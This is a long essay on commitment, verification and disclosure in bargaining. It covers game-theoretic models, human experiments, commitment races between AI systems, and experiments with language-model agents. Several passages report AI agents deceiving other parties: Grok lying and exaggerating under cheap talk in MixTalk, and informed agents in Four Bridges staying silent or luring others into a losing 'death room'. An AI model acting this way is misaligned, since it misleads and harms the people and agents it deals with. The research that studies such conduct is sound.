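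Suppose the prior probability that a sender is committed is 0.1, and a test nobody has tampered with wrongly fails 1 percent of committed senders and wrongly passes 1 percent of flexible ones. A sender that passes is about 92 percent likely to be committed, so the receiver should accept. If the errors are independent, requiring two passes reduces the share of flexible senders who wrongly pass to one in 10,000. Repeating the test doesn't help against a forger with a stolen key, because the false report passes every time. The receiver then needs a second kind of evidence, such as a bond in addition to an attestation, which helps only if the forger can't fake both.

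Random errors can also make a committed sender's genuine proof fail, leading to a conflict in which both sides lose everything. Allowing retries reduces this risk but also gives flexible senders more chances to pass. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of passing, a flexible sender with 100 attempts succeeds 63 percent of the time. To stay below the limit of one forger in six, the receiver can allow at most 18 attempts.

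Noise and imitation can occur together. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, consider a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns. Fighting a competitor loses money, so it pays only if it scares off later ones. A few chains can irrevocably bind themselves to a plan. The rest can announce the same plan for free and then do as they like. The report that competitors get of the announced plan is almost always accurate.

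The report is useless. It doesn't reveal which stores are bound, because the others copy their announcements. It also doesn't reveal what the bound stores will do, because competitors already expect a particular plan and treat any difference as an error. In the last town where a bound store planned to fight, an unbound one would give way. Most stores are unbound, so the competitor would enter anyway, and the bound store would do better not to plan that fight. The same reasoning applies to any town that might be the last, so in equilibrium competitors enter every market and no store fights.

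Imitation alone would do less harm. In the standard model that Adolph and Wolfstetter modify, even a small chance that a store will always fight keeps competitors out until the last few towns, because unbound stores fight to appear bound. They acknowledge that their result rules out stores choosing their plans at random, and that allowing random choice might restore the value of commitment, as it does in Bagwell's game.

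### Receivers who refuse to look

A receiver may also refuse free information. If a sender can choose whether to bind itself and knows that the receiver will not look, it has no reason to bind itself, so refusing to look can earn the receiver 5 units instead of 3.

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people understand this. In their experiment in Copenhagen, player A demanded a share of 100 points, and then player B did the same. If the demands came to more than 100, both got nothing. Before A made a demand, B chose whether to see it. If B sees a demand for 80, B does best to ask for 20, so A has a reason to demand a lot. If A knows that B will not see the demand, an equal split is the natural outcome.

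In one version, A learned whether B had chosen to look. Fewer than 40 percent of B players refused to look at first, but more than 85 percent refused by the end of the 15 rounds. In another version, A did not learn B's choice, so refusing could not affect A's demand. The share of B players who refused settled at about 10 percent. The table gives average points over all rounds.

| | A's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
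|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses to look, and A knows | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B looks, and A knows | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B refuses to look, and A does not know | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B looks, and A does not know | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Refusing to look raised B's earnings by almost half when A knew about the refusal, but lowered them by more than a third when A did not. A's earnings hardly changed when B openly refused to look. B players who saw large demands often rejected them, apparently out of resentment, so A gained little from being able to make them.

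Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, found similar behavior in a different setting. Each player could find out for free which of two games the pair was about to play, and their partner learned whether they had done so. Players recognized that giving up the information could make their partner more cooperative.

Refusing to look is riskier against senders that are already bound, because it cannot undo their commitments. Suppose some senders are already bound and the rest will bind themselves only if the receiver looks. A receiver that looks gets 3 from each sender. One that openly refuses to look, and then resists, gets 5 from each sender that stayed flexible and nothing from those already bound. Refusing is better only if fewer than 40 percent of senders are already bound, the same figure as the acceptance threshold.

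A sender cannot easily compensate the receiver for looking. If looking leads the sender to bind itself, the receiver loses 2 units and the sender gains at most 2, so full compensation would leave the sender no better off than an equal split.

A better approach is to make the commitment hard to miss, for example by publishing it where third parties will mention it. The receiver doesn't have to see it every time. Suppose binding itself reduces the sender's payoff by 0.1 units, and the receiver can't avoid learning, with probability v, whether the sender is bound. If uninformed receivers expect senders to be bound, they accept, and binding is worthwhile once v reaches 5 percent. If they expect senders to be flexible, they resist, and a sender gains by binding itself only if v is above about 73 percent. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report experiments in which the second mover saw the first move only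 some of the time. As the chance of seeing it increased, first movers' advantage grew, or at least did not shrink.

An AI agent may be better than a person at avoiding unwanted information. A person who glances at a letter can't choose to forget it, but a program can pass on the number demanded and delete any proof attached to it. This discourages a sender from binding itself only if the sender knows in advance that the proof will be deleted and believes that the receiver won't secretly look, so the receiver has to prove its own commitment not to look.

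## When both sides can prove commitments

In most of the bargains so far, only one side could bind itself. When both sides can, conflict is still possible even if a receiver can expose every bluff, because both sides may really be committed to their demands.

Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, and each chooses at the same time whether to bind itself to demanding 7. Binding is free, and each agent can then prove its choice perfectly. An agent that stays flexible accepts 3 if it sees proof that the other is bound. The table lists the first agent's payoff first.

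| | Second agent binds itself | Second agent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First agent binds itself | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| First agent stays flexible | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

In two equilibria, one agent binds itself and the other stays flexible, but nothing in the game tells the agents which role to take. If they can't coordinate, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each binds itself with the same probability p. Each must then do equally well by binding itself or staying flexible:

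7(1 − p) = 3p + 5(1 − p), so p = 0.4.

In 16 percent of games, both agents bind themselves and get nothing. Each averages 4.2 units, compared with 5 if neither could commit. Each agent's probability of binding itself equals the receiver's acceptance threshold in the one-sided game because the gains and losses are the same in both games.

Without proof, the agents would have stayed flexible, as before, so proof causes the conflicts here even though nobody bluffs. Larger demands make the problem worse. For a demand of d units, each agent binds itself with probability (d − 5)/5 and averages d(10 − d)/5 units. Conflict occurs 4 percent of the time with demands of 6 and 64 percent of the time with demands of 9, which leave each agent with an average of 1.8 units.

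### The advantage of going first

If one agent can bind itself and prove it before the other chooses, it gets 7 units and the other gets 3. The second agent could still bind itself, but would then get nothing. Being first instead of second is worth 4 units to an agent that can reliably prove its commitment, and nothing to one that cannot.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the result as a race in which agents want to commit as soon as possible. The image comes from the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Being first depends on whether an agent commits before learning of the other's commitment, not strictly on clock time.

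The race to commit first can use up what the agents hope to win. If each can spend units on speed, and whichever spends more commits first, then in equilibrium each spends 2 units on average. Each ends up with 3 on average, the same as an agent that lets the other go first. The firms in Hughes and Williams's model similarly harm one another by competing to lead.

An agent that binds itself quickly also gives up the chance to learn whether the other agent is already bound. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the other agent is already bound for unrelated reasons. An agent that binds itself without checking gets 7 units if the other is free and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.9. An agent that checks first can accept 3 from a bound opponent and bind itself against a free one, for an average of 5.8. But a free opponent might use the delay to bind itself. If the chance of that is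 above about 32 percent, it is better not to check, even though not checking leads to conflict in 30 percent of bargains.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters and choose better commitments, and replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to do so. In one example, two AI systems each resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different theories of fair division to decide what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable request as an attack. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them.

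### Proof that arrives too late

Proof can prevent a clash only if it arrives while one agent can still choose not to commit. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment. Both proofs are then genuine but arrive too late for either AI to act on them.

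Clashes are less likely when proof arrives faster. Suppose each agent plans to bind itself at a random moment within an hour, but will stay flexible if it sees the other's proof first. They clash 19 percent of the time if proof takes six minutes to arrive, and about 3 percent of the time if it takes one minute. Faster verification helps much less if the agents are racing to commit first, because two agents that both bind themselves in the first minute will clash even with a one-minute delay.

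An agent could instead make a revocable commitment, demanding 7 units but settling for 3 if the other agent turns out to be irrevocably bound. Suppose two agents with revocable commitments split the units equally. A revocable commitment is then never worse than plain flexibility, so agents would use it instead. But an irrevocable commitment still gets 7 against a revocable one, and two irrevocable commitments still clash. The payoffs are the same as in the original table, so conflict still occurs 16 percent of the time. The agenda gives the same reason for doubting this solution, that an agent known to back down when demands are incompatible encourages others to make high demands.

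Agents can also refuse to look, as receivers did in an earlier experiment. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an agent that wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but cannot yet prove that it will. Until it can, it might close the channel that would show it the other agent's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by making an aggressive one. This is risky because the other agent might have closed its own channel for the same reason.

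### Does better proof reduce conflict?

Clifton gives three reasons rational agents may end up in costly conflict: they have private information that they cannot or will not disclose, they cannot commit to a peaceful settlement, or they fail to coordinate. Disclosure and credible promises can address the first two. But incompatible commitments are a coordination failure, and better proof does not remove them, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

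Clifton also warns that small improvements in credibility could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make more threats. Clifton's evidence is unpublished modeling, but a variant of the demand game shows how this could happen. Suppose that each attempt to make a provable commitment succeeds with probability v and otherwise leaves the agent visibly flexible. When v is 0.4 or less, both agents always try, because a clash is unlikely enough to risk. Both succeed with probability v², so raising v from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the conflict rate from 4 to 16 percent and lowers each agent's average payoff from 4.8 to 4.2. Above 0.4, agents try less often and the conflict rate stays at 16 percent.

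Better proof reduces waste when commitments already exist for other reasons. In the one-sided demand game with a prior of 0.3, free proof prevents conflicts that would otherwise waste 3 units per bargain. In the two-sided game, where agents bind themselves because they can prove it, proof causes an average loss of 1.6 units per bargain. Whether proof helps overall therefore depends on how many existing commitments it reveals and how many new ones it encourages.

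More reliable commitments may also help in larger groups. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can each declare a minimum share before voting on a proposal. When agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, but efficient ones also exist if the group is small enough and declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority or supermajority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient.

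### How bargainers can avoid a clash

People in one experiment avoided most of these conflicts. In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), 288 students in Jena, Germany, played 16 rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, one player proposed how to divide 12 euros and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players could first simultaneously bind themselves to a minimum share.

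Responders and proposers both tended to commit to about 6 euros, although the standard theory predicts that responders will claim 10 and proposers will not commit at all. In the late rounds almost every bargain succeeded, while responders still rejected many offers in an ordinary version without commitments. These players could choose how much to demand, and two demands for half are compatible. The result is good evidence that the ability to commit need not lead to conflict when both sides recognize the same fair division. It is weaker evidence about agents like those in Kokotajlo's example, which have different ideas of fairness.

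How long commitments last also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) reports that Ellingsen and Miettinen had found that aggressive, incompatible attempts at commitment may be unavoidable if commitments are irreversible, cheap and not certain to succeed. The 2015 paper instead studies commitments that lapse after each round. The players take turns making offers, and before each offer both can commit to a minimum share at a small cost that rises with the share.

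The player whose turn it is to propose has no reason to commit, because it can see the responder's minimum, offer exactly that, and keep the rest. Only the responder commits, and the two players agree immediately. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent, with many possible rounds and negligible costs, the responder gets about 5.3 of 10 units and the proposer 4.7. AI agents could build similar expiry dates into their commitments, but they would also need to agree on who makes the first offer.

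Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, also finds immediate agreement in a model where commitment comes from the cost of conceding. That result applies to "familiar bargainers", whom Dutta models by excluding outcomes the players would renegotiate.

### Conditional commitments

Proof can also support commitments to cooperate. A version of CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with its own copies, could split the units equally with a copy and resist every other opponent. If both agents prove that they are running it, each gets 5 units. Clifton cites a general result about conditional commitments. Like the folk theorem for conditional disclosure, it allows many efficient equilibria.

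But a division of 7 and 3 can also be an equilibrium, so the agents may choose programs suited to different outcomes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. One owner gets a payoff of 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, while the other gets 1 from the first and 3 from the second. Each owner gets 1 from a third slot, and nothing if the assistants don't reach an agreement.

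Each assistant can read the other's program, but only after choosing its own. If each thinks the other will probably yield to a program that always insists on its own slot, both will submit such programs. The owners then fail to meet, though both would have preferred the third slot to no meeting.

### Fallback rules

Clifton suggests that agents could prepare for such failures with a hierarchy of commitments, where each level specifies how to bargain if the commitments at the previous level are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced a related idea, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of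 getting it as it would have had of winning the war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues achieve such improvements with programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default demand and a set of fallback outcomes that it would accept. If the defaults clash, the programs compare their sets and choose an outcome that appears in both. If the sets have no outcome in common, the programs carry out their defaults.

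In the demand game, each agent could agree to any fallback that gives it at least 3 units and gives the other exactly 3. The only fallback that meets both agents' conditions is 3 each, which they could reach by destroying 4 units. Destroying those units protects each agent's bargaining position, because an opponent that insists on 7 gets no more from the fallback than it would have got by giving in. If the agents still bound themselves 40 percent of the time, the fallback would raise their average payoff from 4.2 to 4.68.

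DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents always expect to do at least as well if they are willing to renegotiate to this point as they would if they were not. Each then gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, which is 3 units here. The main assumption is that each agent is certain the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The agents must also be able to read each other's programs.

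Some fallback arrangements need less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses only promises that others can check afterwards. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can act by announcing a claim or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each loses 10.

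Each country writes its choice on a piece of paper instead of acting immediately, and both promise to follow a joint plan that depends on the two choices. The plans use options the countries would not otherwise choose, such as letting a lottery decide which of them may claim the whole seaway. Under the paper's formula, a payoff of v in the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2, so 2 becomes 3.2, 5 stays the same, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper's table gives −5.5 for the last, which does not fit the formula.) The new game has the same structure as the old one, and if the countries play it the same way, neither can end up worse off.

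This method cannot help in the demand game. Every outcome except a clash already divides all 10 units, so the new game would have to leave those payoffs unchanged. The only formula of this kind that does so also leaves the payoff from a clash at zero.

### When a fallback encourages demands

A fallback makes conflict less harmful, so agents may take more risks. The agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful. The table shows the symmetric equilibrium of the demand game when both agents know the fallback payoff each will get if they clash.

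| Fallback payoff for each agent | Chance that an agent binds itself | Bargains that end in a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 3.67 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 3 |

With a fallback of 3, an agent loses nothing by binding itself, so both agents always do. The rule would have helped if demands had stayed the same, but instead it leaves both agents worse off than they would be without it.

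The agenda therefore includes the question of what conditions an agent should meet before others agree to a fallback with it. Under participation independence, the agent must make the same demand whether or not its opponent has agreed to the fallback. This rules out an agent that demands more only from opponents that offer protection, but not the outcome in the table's last row, where agents demand 7 from everyone because they expect most opponents to have a fallback.

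A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that its opponent would not take part. This would prevent the outcome in the last row, but it is harder to prove that an agent meets it. An agent's code can show how the agent responds to different opponents, but not which program its owner would have chosen if no fallback had been available.

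Surrogate goals might avoid part of this difficulty. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something harmless, which others can threaten instead of what its owner values. Clifton's example is a threat to simulate clouds. If the agent responds to such threats exactly as it would to real ones, its opponent can bargain just as effectively, but carrying out a threat does less damage. Clifton suggests adopting the goal before making any demands, so that the agent setting them has something to lose. Opponents might then need to verify only that the agent's goal has changed, though Clifton leaves open whether this would be enough.

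## How people and language models respond to missing proof

Most of the arguments so far assume that a receiver notices when proof is missing and works out why. If receivers don't, a flexible agent can keep bluffing even when every committed agent could prove its commitment for free. Economists have tested for decades whether people make this inference, usually with senders who hold good or bad news about a product or a firm. Researchers have recently begun related tests on language models.

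### People who see a blank

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silent senders, at least without repeated feedback. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs, so their errors came from mistaken beliefs about silence rather than careless guessing.

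Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, used a version of the same game. In each of 30 rounds, a computer gives the sender a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender can reveal the number or leave the message blank, but cannot lie. Two receivers then each guess the number. The sender earns more when the guesses are higher, and each receiver earns

110 − 20 × (distance between guess and number)^1.4 points.

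A receiver who infers nothing from a blank will guess 3, the middle of the range. If senders with a 1 or a 2 hide their number and all others reveal theirs, a guess of 3 earns about 74 points on average, while a guess of 1.5 earns about 102. If receivers guess 1.5, senders with a 2 will reveal it too, which completes the unraveling.

Receivers could also guess half-numbers, because allowing only whole numbers could have stopped the unraveling. With only whole numbers, a receiver who thought 1 and 2 equally likely would do equally well guessing either, so in one equilibrium senders with a 1 and senders with a 2 would both stay silent and the receiver would guess 2.

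Montero and Sheth tested whether a more natural setting would make people more skeptical. In one version, the two receivers could chat for up to 60 seconds before guessing. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither change significantly affected the guesses. In every version, many senders with numbers above 1 stayed silent, and receivers overestimated the hidden numbers.

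Unraveling requires both senders and receivers to act on the argument, and neither group did so fully. Given how receivers actually guessed, senders with middling numbers would have earned more by revealing them more often.

These results mostly describe people who have not yet learned from their mistakes. Montero and Sheth modeled the basic version of their game on one in which players got no feedback, and Jin and colleagues found that people were not skeptical enough specifically when they did not get repeated feedback. A person who bargains once cannot learn from such feedback, but an AI agent might if its developer trains it on the outcomes of many earlier bargains.

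### When the receiver is a competitor

The failure also occurs outside guessing games. In *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998), pairs of students played competing producers. The price was 20 francs minus their total output, and in the first experiment both producers had the same unit cost of 2, 4 or 6 francs. One student, the manager, had a 100, 90 or 70 percent chance of learning the cost, and both students knew that chance. A manager who learned the cost could disclose it to the other student.

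A manager who learns that the cost is 6 should want the rival to know, because the rival will then produce less. In theory, each producer makes about 4.7 units when both know the cost is 6, and 6 units when both know it is 2. A rival that knows the manager is informed should therefore take silence to mean a cost of 2 and produce 6 units. A manager facing a cost of 6 would then earn about 16 francs by staying silent and 22 by disclosing the cost.

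As predicted, managers were more likely to disclose high costs than low ones. But they disclosed less often when they were certain to be informed than when they might not be, the reverse of the prediction. In a second experiment, managers could learn only their own costs. Those who were always informed withheld their costs more often than they disclosed them, and rivals produced about the same amount whatever they heard. A manager loses little by withholding from a rival like that. Each experiment had only 24 managers, spread over the three probabilities of being informed, so the results are better evidence that full disclosure can fail than of how often it does.

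Some earlier experiments matched the theory more closely. Ackert and colleagues describe a series of experiments by King and Wallin in which investors bid for an asset after hearing from a manager who might know its value. The results supported the prediction of full disclosure when investors knew that the manager was informed and there were rules against fraud. When investors did not know whether the manager was informed, disclosure was only partial, as Dye predicted in his argument about uninformed managers. So people can produce unraveling in some markets, even though they often fail to in simpler games.

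### Vague and complicated disclosures

A sender who has to disclose information may still be able to obscure it by making the report complicated. In a second experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, which helped them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading those reports. The results are consistent with receivers either overlooking the motive for complexity or overestimating their own ability to deal with it.

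*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found that senders also profit from vague statements, again at the expense of less sophisticated receivers. Requiring precise statements made the messages easier to interpret, but fewer kinds of sender disclosed anything. Silence misled the same receivers, so the requirement may not have helped them.

When a commitment is proved through code, a receiver can in theory treat a needlessly complicated program like silence. These experiments suggest that many people would instead try to read the program and misjudge it.

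### How much naivety the demand game can tolerate

An overly generous guess always lowers the receiver's payoff in the number game, but a mistaken estimate in the demand game does so only if it leads to the wrong choice. Moderate skepticism can therefore be enough in the demand game.

If every committed sender offers proof, the receiver should lower its estimate of the probability that the sender is committed to 0 after an unproven claim. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and moves only part of the way. Its threshold for accepting a demand for 7 units is 0.4, so it resists if it moves more than a fifth of the way to 0. For a demand for 6 units, the threshold is 0.2, so it resists only if it moves more than three-fifths of the way.

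A flexible sender facing a partly skeptical receiver should therefore keep its bluffs modest. A demand for 9 units, with a threshold of 0.8, would fail even if the receiver inferred nothing from the missing proof. With a prior of 0.3, the receiver would resist a demand for 7 whether or not it noticed that the proof was missing, so an experiment at that prior could not show which was true.

### Language models that can check some facts

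*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which one language model tries to persuade another. The sender plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller with private information about 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. Only half of the attributes are checkable, and the receiver gets two to four checks when there are 12 attributes and three to eight when there are 24. It then estimates the score of every attribute, including those the sender left out.

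For some attributes, the sender gains when the receiver's estimate is accurate, and for others when the estimate is high. Both models have this information. Each claim reduces the sender's reward, and each check reduces the receiver's. If a fully reliable check exposes a false claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round.

Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 rounds in each size of game. The table shows the models' results as receivers in the smaller game. Accuracy measures how close their estimates were to the truth, and the average payoff is roughly accuracy minus the cost of checks.

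| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Average payoff | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.03 |

GPT-4.1-mini estimated the attributes about as well as the others, but it spent so much on checks that it would have done better making far fewer. Being able to verify claims helps a receiver little if it can't judge when a check is worth the cost.

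The last column measures most directly how the receiver interpreted silence. For each attribute the sender left out, Mahmud and colleagues subtracted the receiver's estimate from the average value it should have expected in advance. They weighted these differences by importance and added them up. A positive total means the receiver assumed omitted attributes were worse than average, and a total of 0 means that on balance it drew no unfavorable conclusion.

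All the totals are small, but they should be compared with the highest possible score. In the smaller game, senders left out attributes that carried about 28 percent of the total weight. If values run from 0 to 1 and the expected average is 0.5, a receiver that assumed the worst about all of these attributes would score about 0.14. On that scale, a score of 0.10 shows substantial pessimism and 0.03 shows slight pessimism. If the measure instead uses the original scale from 0 to 4, the maximum is about 0.55 and all five receivers were only mildly pessimistic.

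The result is clearer in the larger game, where senders left out about 59 percent of the weight, so a receiver that always assumed the worst would score at least 0.30. Gemini scored 0.00, Kimi −0.01 and GPT-4.1-mini −0.02. These three models treated the omitted attributes, taken together, as average.

That was not necessarily a mistake, because senders in MixTalk often have innocent reasons to omit something. A sender's claims cost 0.07 to 0.17 in total on average, while the average payoff was about 0.5, so it made sense to leave out minor attributes even when they were good. An omission also reveals little if the sender wanted the receiver to estimate that attribute accurately, or if the receiver could not have checked it. The measure also adds positive and negative differences, so a receiver that was rightly skeptical about some omissions and too generous about others could still score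 0. The scores therefore show that these models did not treat every omission as the worst possible news, but not whether they recognized the omissions that warranted skepticism.

Gemini left out more than any other model when it was the sender, and Mahmud and colleagues think this aroused suspicion. It had the lowest average payoff as a sender in the smaller game, 0.43, but GPT-4.1-mini left out just as much and earned 0.47. Gemini's explanations were also unconvincing: a judging model scored them 1.02 out of 5 and scored every other sender above 3.8. The omissions alone may therefore not explain Gemini's poor results.

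### More proof, less pessimism

To test the effect of credibility, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok try to persuade GPT-5-mini in the ordinary game and in two variants. In the cheap-talk version, the sender could make claims without penalty and the receiver could not check them. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

Grok's messages contained far more lies and exaggerations under cheap talk than under disclosure. Under disclosure, its messages contained few invented claims and instead revealed the favorable attributes and left out the rest, as human senders' messages do. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk.

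GPT-5-mini also became more pessimistic about omitted attributes as claims became less credible. The skeptical inference predicts the opposite, because an omission is worse news when the sender could have proved the attribute. GPT-5-mini seems to have responded to a generally untrustworthy situation rather than to the absence of available proof. This is the study's most suggestive result about unproven claims, but it comes from one pair of models. The versions also differed in what claims cost, and a sender that omits a free claim might look suspicious for that reason alone.

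Experience might improve a model's judgment, as feedback does for people. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a short summary of how the tournament's best receivers had used their checks. In the larger game, Grok's spending on checks then fell by 19 percent and its payoff rose by 6 percent. The summary gave no advice about omissions, so the result doesn't show whether models could learn to interpret silence the same way.

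### A promise of secrecy, with and without attestation

Conditional disclosure works only if an agent can recognize when the other side is bound. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using the arrangement from *NDAI Agreements*, where agents negotiate over an invention inside protected hardware that deletes everything if they fail to agree. A seller's agent should describe the invention fully if it trusts the protection and be guarded if it doesn't.

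Bottazzi and Park had first tried the idea in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate secret alliances. Language models that could negotiate under this protection formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that negotiated normally. The protected models may not have understood or believed that their messages were safe.

In the main experiment, a buyer asks about an invention and the seller's agent replies. Ten models played the seller for ten inventions in four scenarios, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing about the invention) to 1 (revealed everything). The table gives average scores for all ten models together and for three of them individually.

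| | Told there is no protection | Told there is protection | Told there is protection, and attestation passes | Told there is protection, but attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

A claim of protection alone raised the average score by 0.142, or almost half. Adding a successful attestation raised it by only another 0.023. On average, the models responded about six times as strongly to the claim as to the proof.

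Individual models differed widely from the average. Seven disclosed more when the attestation passed, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly reacted to the claim but more than doubled its disclosure when it had proof, as a careful receiver should. Grok 3 behaved similarly. GPT-5.2 disclosed about the same amount with or without proof. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 71 percent less after a successful attestation than after a bare claim, and Kimi K2.5 disclosed 20 percent less.

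A failed attestation had a much more consistent effect. All ten models disclosed less than they did after the bare claim, and the average fell well below the score for models told there was no protection. This is sensible, because a failed check suggests that someone may be lying about security, which is worse than having none. Every model also disclosed more after a successful attestation than after a failed one, including the three that the successful attestation had made more cautious. So the models could tell good evidence from bad, but many of them treated a claim with good evidence much like a claim with none.

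The models' trust was more reasonable than Bottazzi and Park's description of them as partially gullible suggests. The claim of protection came from the models' own instructions, not from the buyer, who would have had a reason to lie. The models had no information that an honest source would normally have supplied an attestation, so its absence was not suspicious. The experiment measures how far models trust an unproven assurance, but it doesn't test whether they understand what missing proof implies.

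The study also did not use real protected hardware. Its attestation was a tool that returned "true" or "false", which kept the evidence simple but did not test whether a model could verify a real signed report. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of belief, because a model may withhold details out of general caution even when it is sure they are safe. The remaining models in the study were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4 and MiniMax M2.5.

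### A rule that rejects silence

Developers can build the skeptical inference in as a rule instead of relying on a model to draw it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, did this in a simulation with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposes financial trades and a risk manager that approves or rejects them. The trader can attach claims in a fixed format, such as whether the trade is a hedge and whether its risk is within the limit, and the risk manager may audit some of them. The system rejects any proposal that lacks these claims unless the trade is clearly safe.

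When traders could attach claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 percent of trades that were close to the limit but acceptable. When they could not, it approved about 9 percent of these trades when it audited no proposals and none when it audited every proposal. When it audited 30 percent of proposals, the two agents' joint payoff averaged 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without.

The rule required the rejections, so the low approval rates are not evidence that GPT-4.1 would treat silence as a bad sign without it. They show that such a rule blocks acceptable trades when good senders cannot provide evidence. All of the rejected borderline trades complied with the limits. The silent traders were in the same position as committed agents on machines that cannot attest, but under the rule GPT-4.1 had to treat them as if they had chosen to stay silent.

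Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits with keeping traders honest, but by their own formula the audits were too rare to do that. Ignoring the small cost of writing the claims, a trader that gains V from a bad trade and loses L if caught should lie unless the chance of being caught is at least V/(V + L). That threshold is one in three when the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, and two in three when the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. The system audited only 30 percent of proposals, yet bad trades made up just 0.2 percent of approvals in the first case and 0.4 percent in the second.

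Approval was also nearly perfect without audits, when the claims were in a fixed format but could not be verified. GPT-4.1's tendency to report truthfully probably explains more of the result than deterrence does. A trader built to exploit the system might behave differently. The study also did not test traders who explained themselves in ordinary prose, so it can't separate the effect of checkable claims from the effect of more information.

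### True warnings that nobody can prove

Too much skepticism can be as harmful as too little. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language models choose among four rooms in a simulated world. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to a model alone in a room and less to models that share one. Any model that enters the fourth, a "death room", loses 1 point. One model knows which room this is but cannot prove it, and the others don't know that any model has this information.

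The informed agent often kept quiet or lured others into the death room, but in 79 of 392 games it acted honestly. About half of the 237 agents that received a warning in these 79 games questioned it. Of the agents that questioned the warning, 44 percent later entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of those that didn't.

The agents had reason to doubt warnings without proof. Such a warning could easily have been a trick, because an agent that falsely called a good room deadly might get all the food in it. The comparison doesn't prove that doubt caused the bad choices, since agents that questioned warnings may have differed in other ways.

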